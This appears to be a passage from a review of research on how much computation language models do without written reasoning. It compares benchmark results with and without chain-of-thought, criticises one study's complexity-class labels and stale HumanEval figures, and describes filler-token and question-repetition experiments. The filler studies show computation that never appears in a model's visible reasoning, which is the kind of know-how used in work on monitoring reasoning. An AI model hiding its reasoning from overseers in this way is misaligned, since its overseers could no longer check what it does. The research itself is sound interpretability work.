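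The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B. To check the labels, Kurtulush had another language model sort the questions by type of computation. The last column shows how often that model chose the type he had assigned to the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Assigned class | Direct | With reasoning | Agreement on type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | P-complete | 39.9% | 93.8% | 96% |
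| MATH (competition problems) | P-complete | 31.9% | 87.3% | 87% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | L | 62.2% | 85.4% | 4.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | TC0 | 82.0% | 84.4% | 59% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | TC0 | 94.5% | 95.2% | 1.5% |

Reasoning raised all three models' accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics benchmarks, but by at most 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC. On HumanEval, it helped the two larger models but lowered the smallest one's accuracy by 28.7 points, a drop Kurtulush does not explain.

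The pattern is clear, but the class labels add little to it. A complexity class describes how the resources for a problem grow with input size, while a benchmark is a finite list of questions. GSM8K problems take about eight arithmetic operations at most, which constant-depth circuits can carry out in sequence. GSM8K's label is also doubtful for another reason. Kurtulush treats GSM8K as a chain of function applications, which he calls P-complete, and HumanEval as pointer chasing, which he puts in L. But applying a chain of functions given as tables requires storing only the current result, so that problem is in L too, however long the chain.

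The labels for the easy benchmarks are no more reliable. ARC is labeled "sparse parity", the parity of a few selected bits, but the second model classified most of its questions as factual recall. Overall agreement between the labels was 0.293 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.7 target Kurtulush set before the study. He accepts that real benchmarks mix several types of computation, and warns that the models may have seen MMLU and ARC questions in training, which would leave little for reasoning to improve.

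Comparing questions within a benchmark is more informative. Without written reasoning, Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy on GSM8K was 54% on both one-step problems and those with two or three steps, 18% on those with four to six, and 7% on those with seven or more. With reasoning, its accuracy stayed between 91% and 98%. Only 14 problems had seven or more steps, but accuracy without reasoning also fell steadily on MATH, from 45.5% on the problems rated shallowest to 15.4% on the deepest.

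Kurtulush reports the same gradient for HumanEval, but those figures look mistaken. His direct accuracies for the depth groups average 15.9%, which was the overall accuracy in an earlier draft. He corrected the overall figure to 62.2% after finding that stray markup had made working programs fail, but apparently did not update the breakdown by depth.

Even on GSM8K, depth can't be the only obstacle. The model solved only 54% of the one-step problems when it answered directly, compared with 98% when it reasoned first. Kurtulush also tested versions of the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and the benefit of reasoning stayed between 60 and 65 points. He concludes that the effect is architectural. The test makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but a model that had never learned to do several calculations in one pass would give the same result.

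### Blank tokens and repeated questions

Adding filler is a more direct way to separate depth from other limits. Brauer and colleagues tested open-weight models with filler (dots, counting sequences or letters of the alphabet) between the question and the answer. The table shows the models' accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | | |
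| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Like the padding in the theorems, filler dots give the model more positions but no more layers. At layer 5, the computation at a dot can use results from earlier tokens only up to layer 4, so no path from the question to the answer passes through more layers than the model has. The dots are also the same for every question, so unlike written steps, they don't carry results back to the first layer.

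The argument holds even if the model writes the dots itself. Kimi K2.5 did so in 71% of attempts when its prompt asked for it. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Each token required another forward pass, but the filler didn't record any results.

Brauer and colleagues also searched for intermediate results inside the models by converting the vectors at each layer into the tokens those vectors would predict. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations without filler, the intermediate results appeared in successively later layers at the answer position. With 25 filler dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. The computation with filler thus looked more like an ordinary forward pass spread over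 more positions than like a written chain of reasoning.

The model also used the information stored at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored vectors at 100 dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's most likely answers to the second question. In 13% of cases, the model gave the first question's answer.

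Some gains from filler may not come from such computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code, and found that filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. The effect depended on the model, the task and the kind of filler. On multiplication with Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that most reduced accuracy when the prompt had no solved examples gave the largest gains when it had five or ten. On multiplication without examples, some of the gain remained even when Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler to the question. The model can't have used the filler positions to work on the problem, and they suggest that the filler changed how the model distributed its attention or shifted the positions of later tokens.

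Repeating the question has a similar effect. On Greenblatt's competition problems, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, the same gain as counting to 300. Masking prevents the first words of a question from attending to later ones, but every word in a second copy can attend to the entire first copy. Repetition thus gives the model more positions with access to the whole question, again without adding layers.

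Filler roughly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions and DeepSeek V3's on systems of equations. Filler adds no depth, so both models already had enough layers to answer the additional questions they got right. Something other than depth had made them fail those questions without filler.
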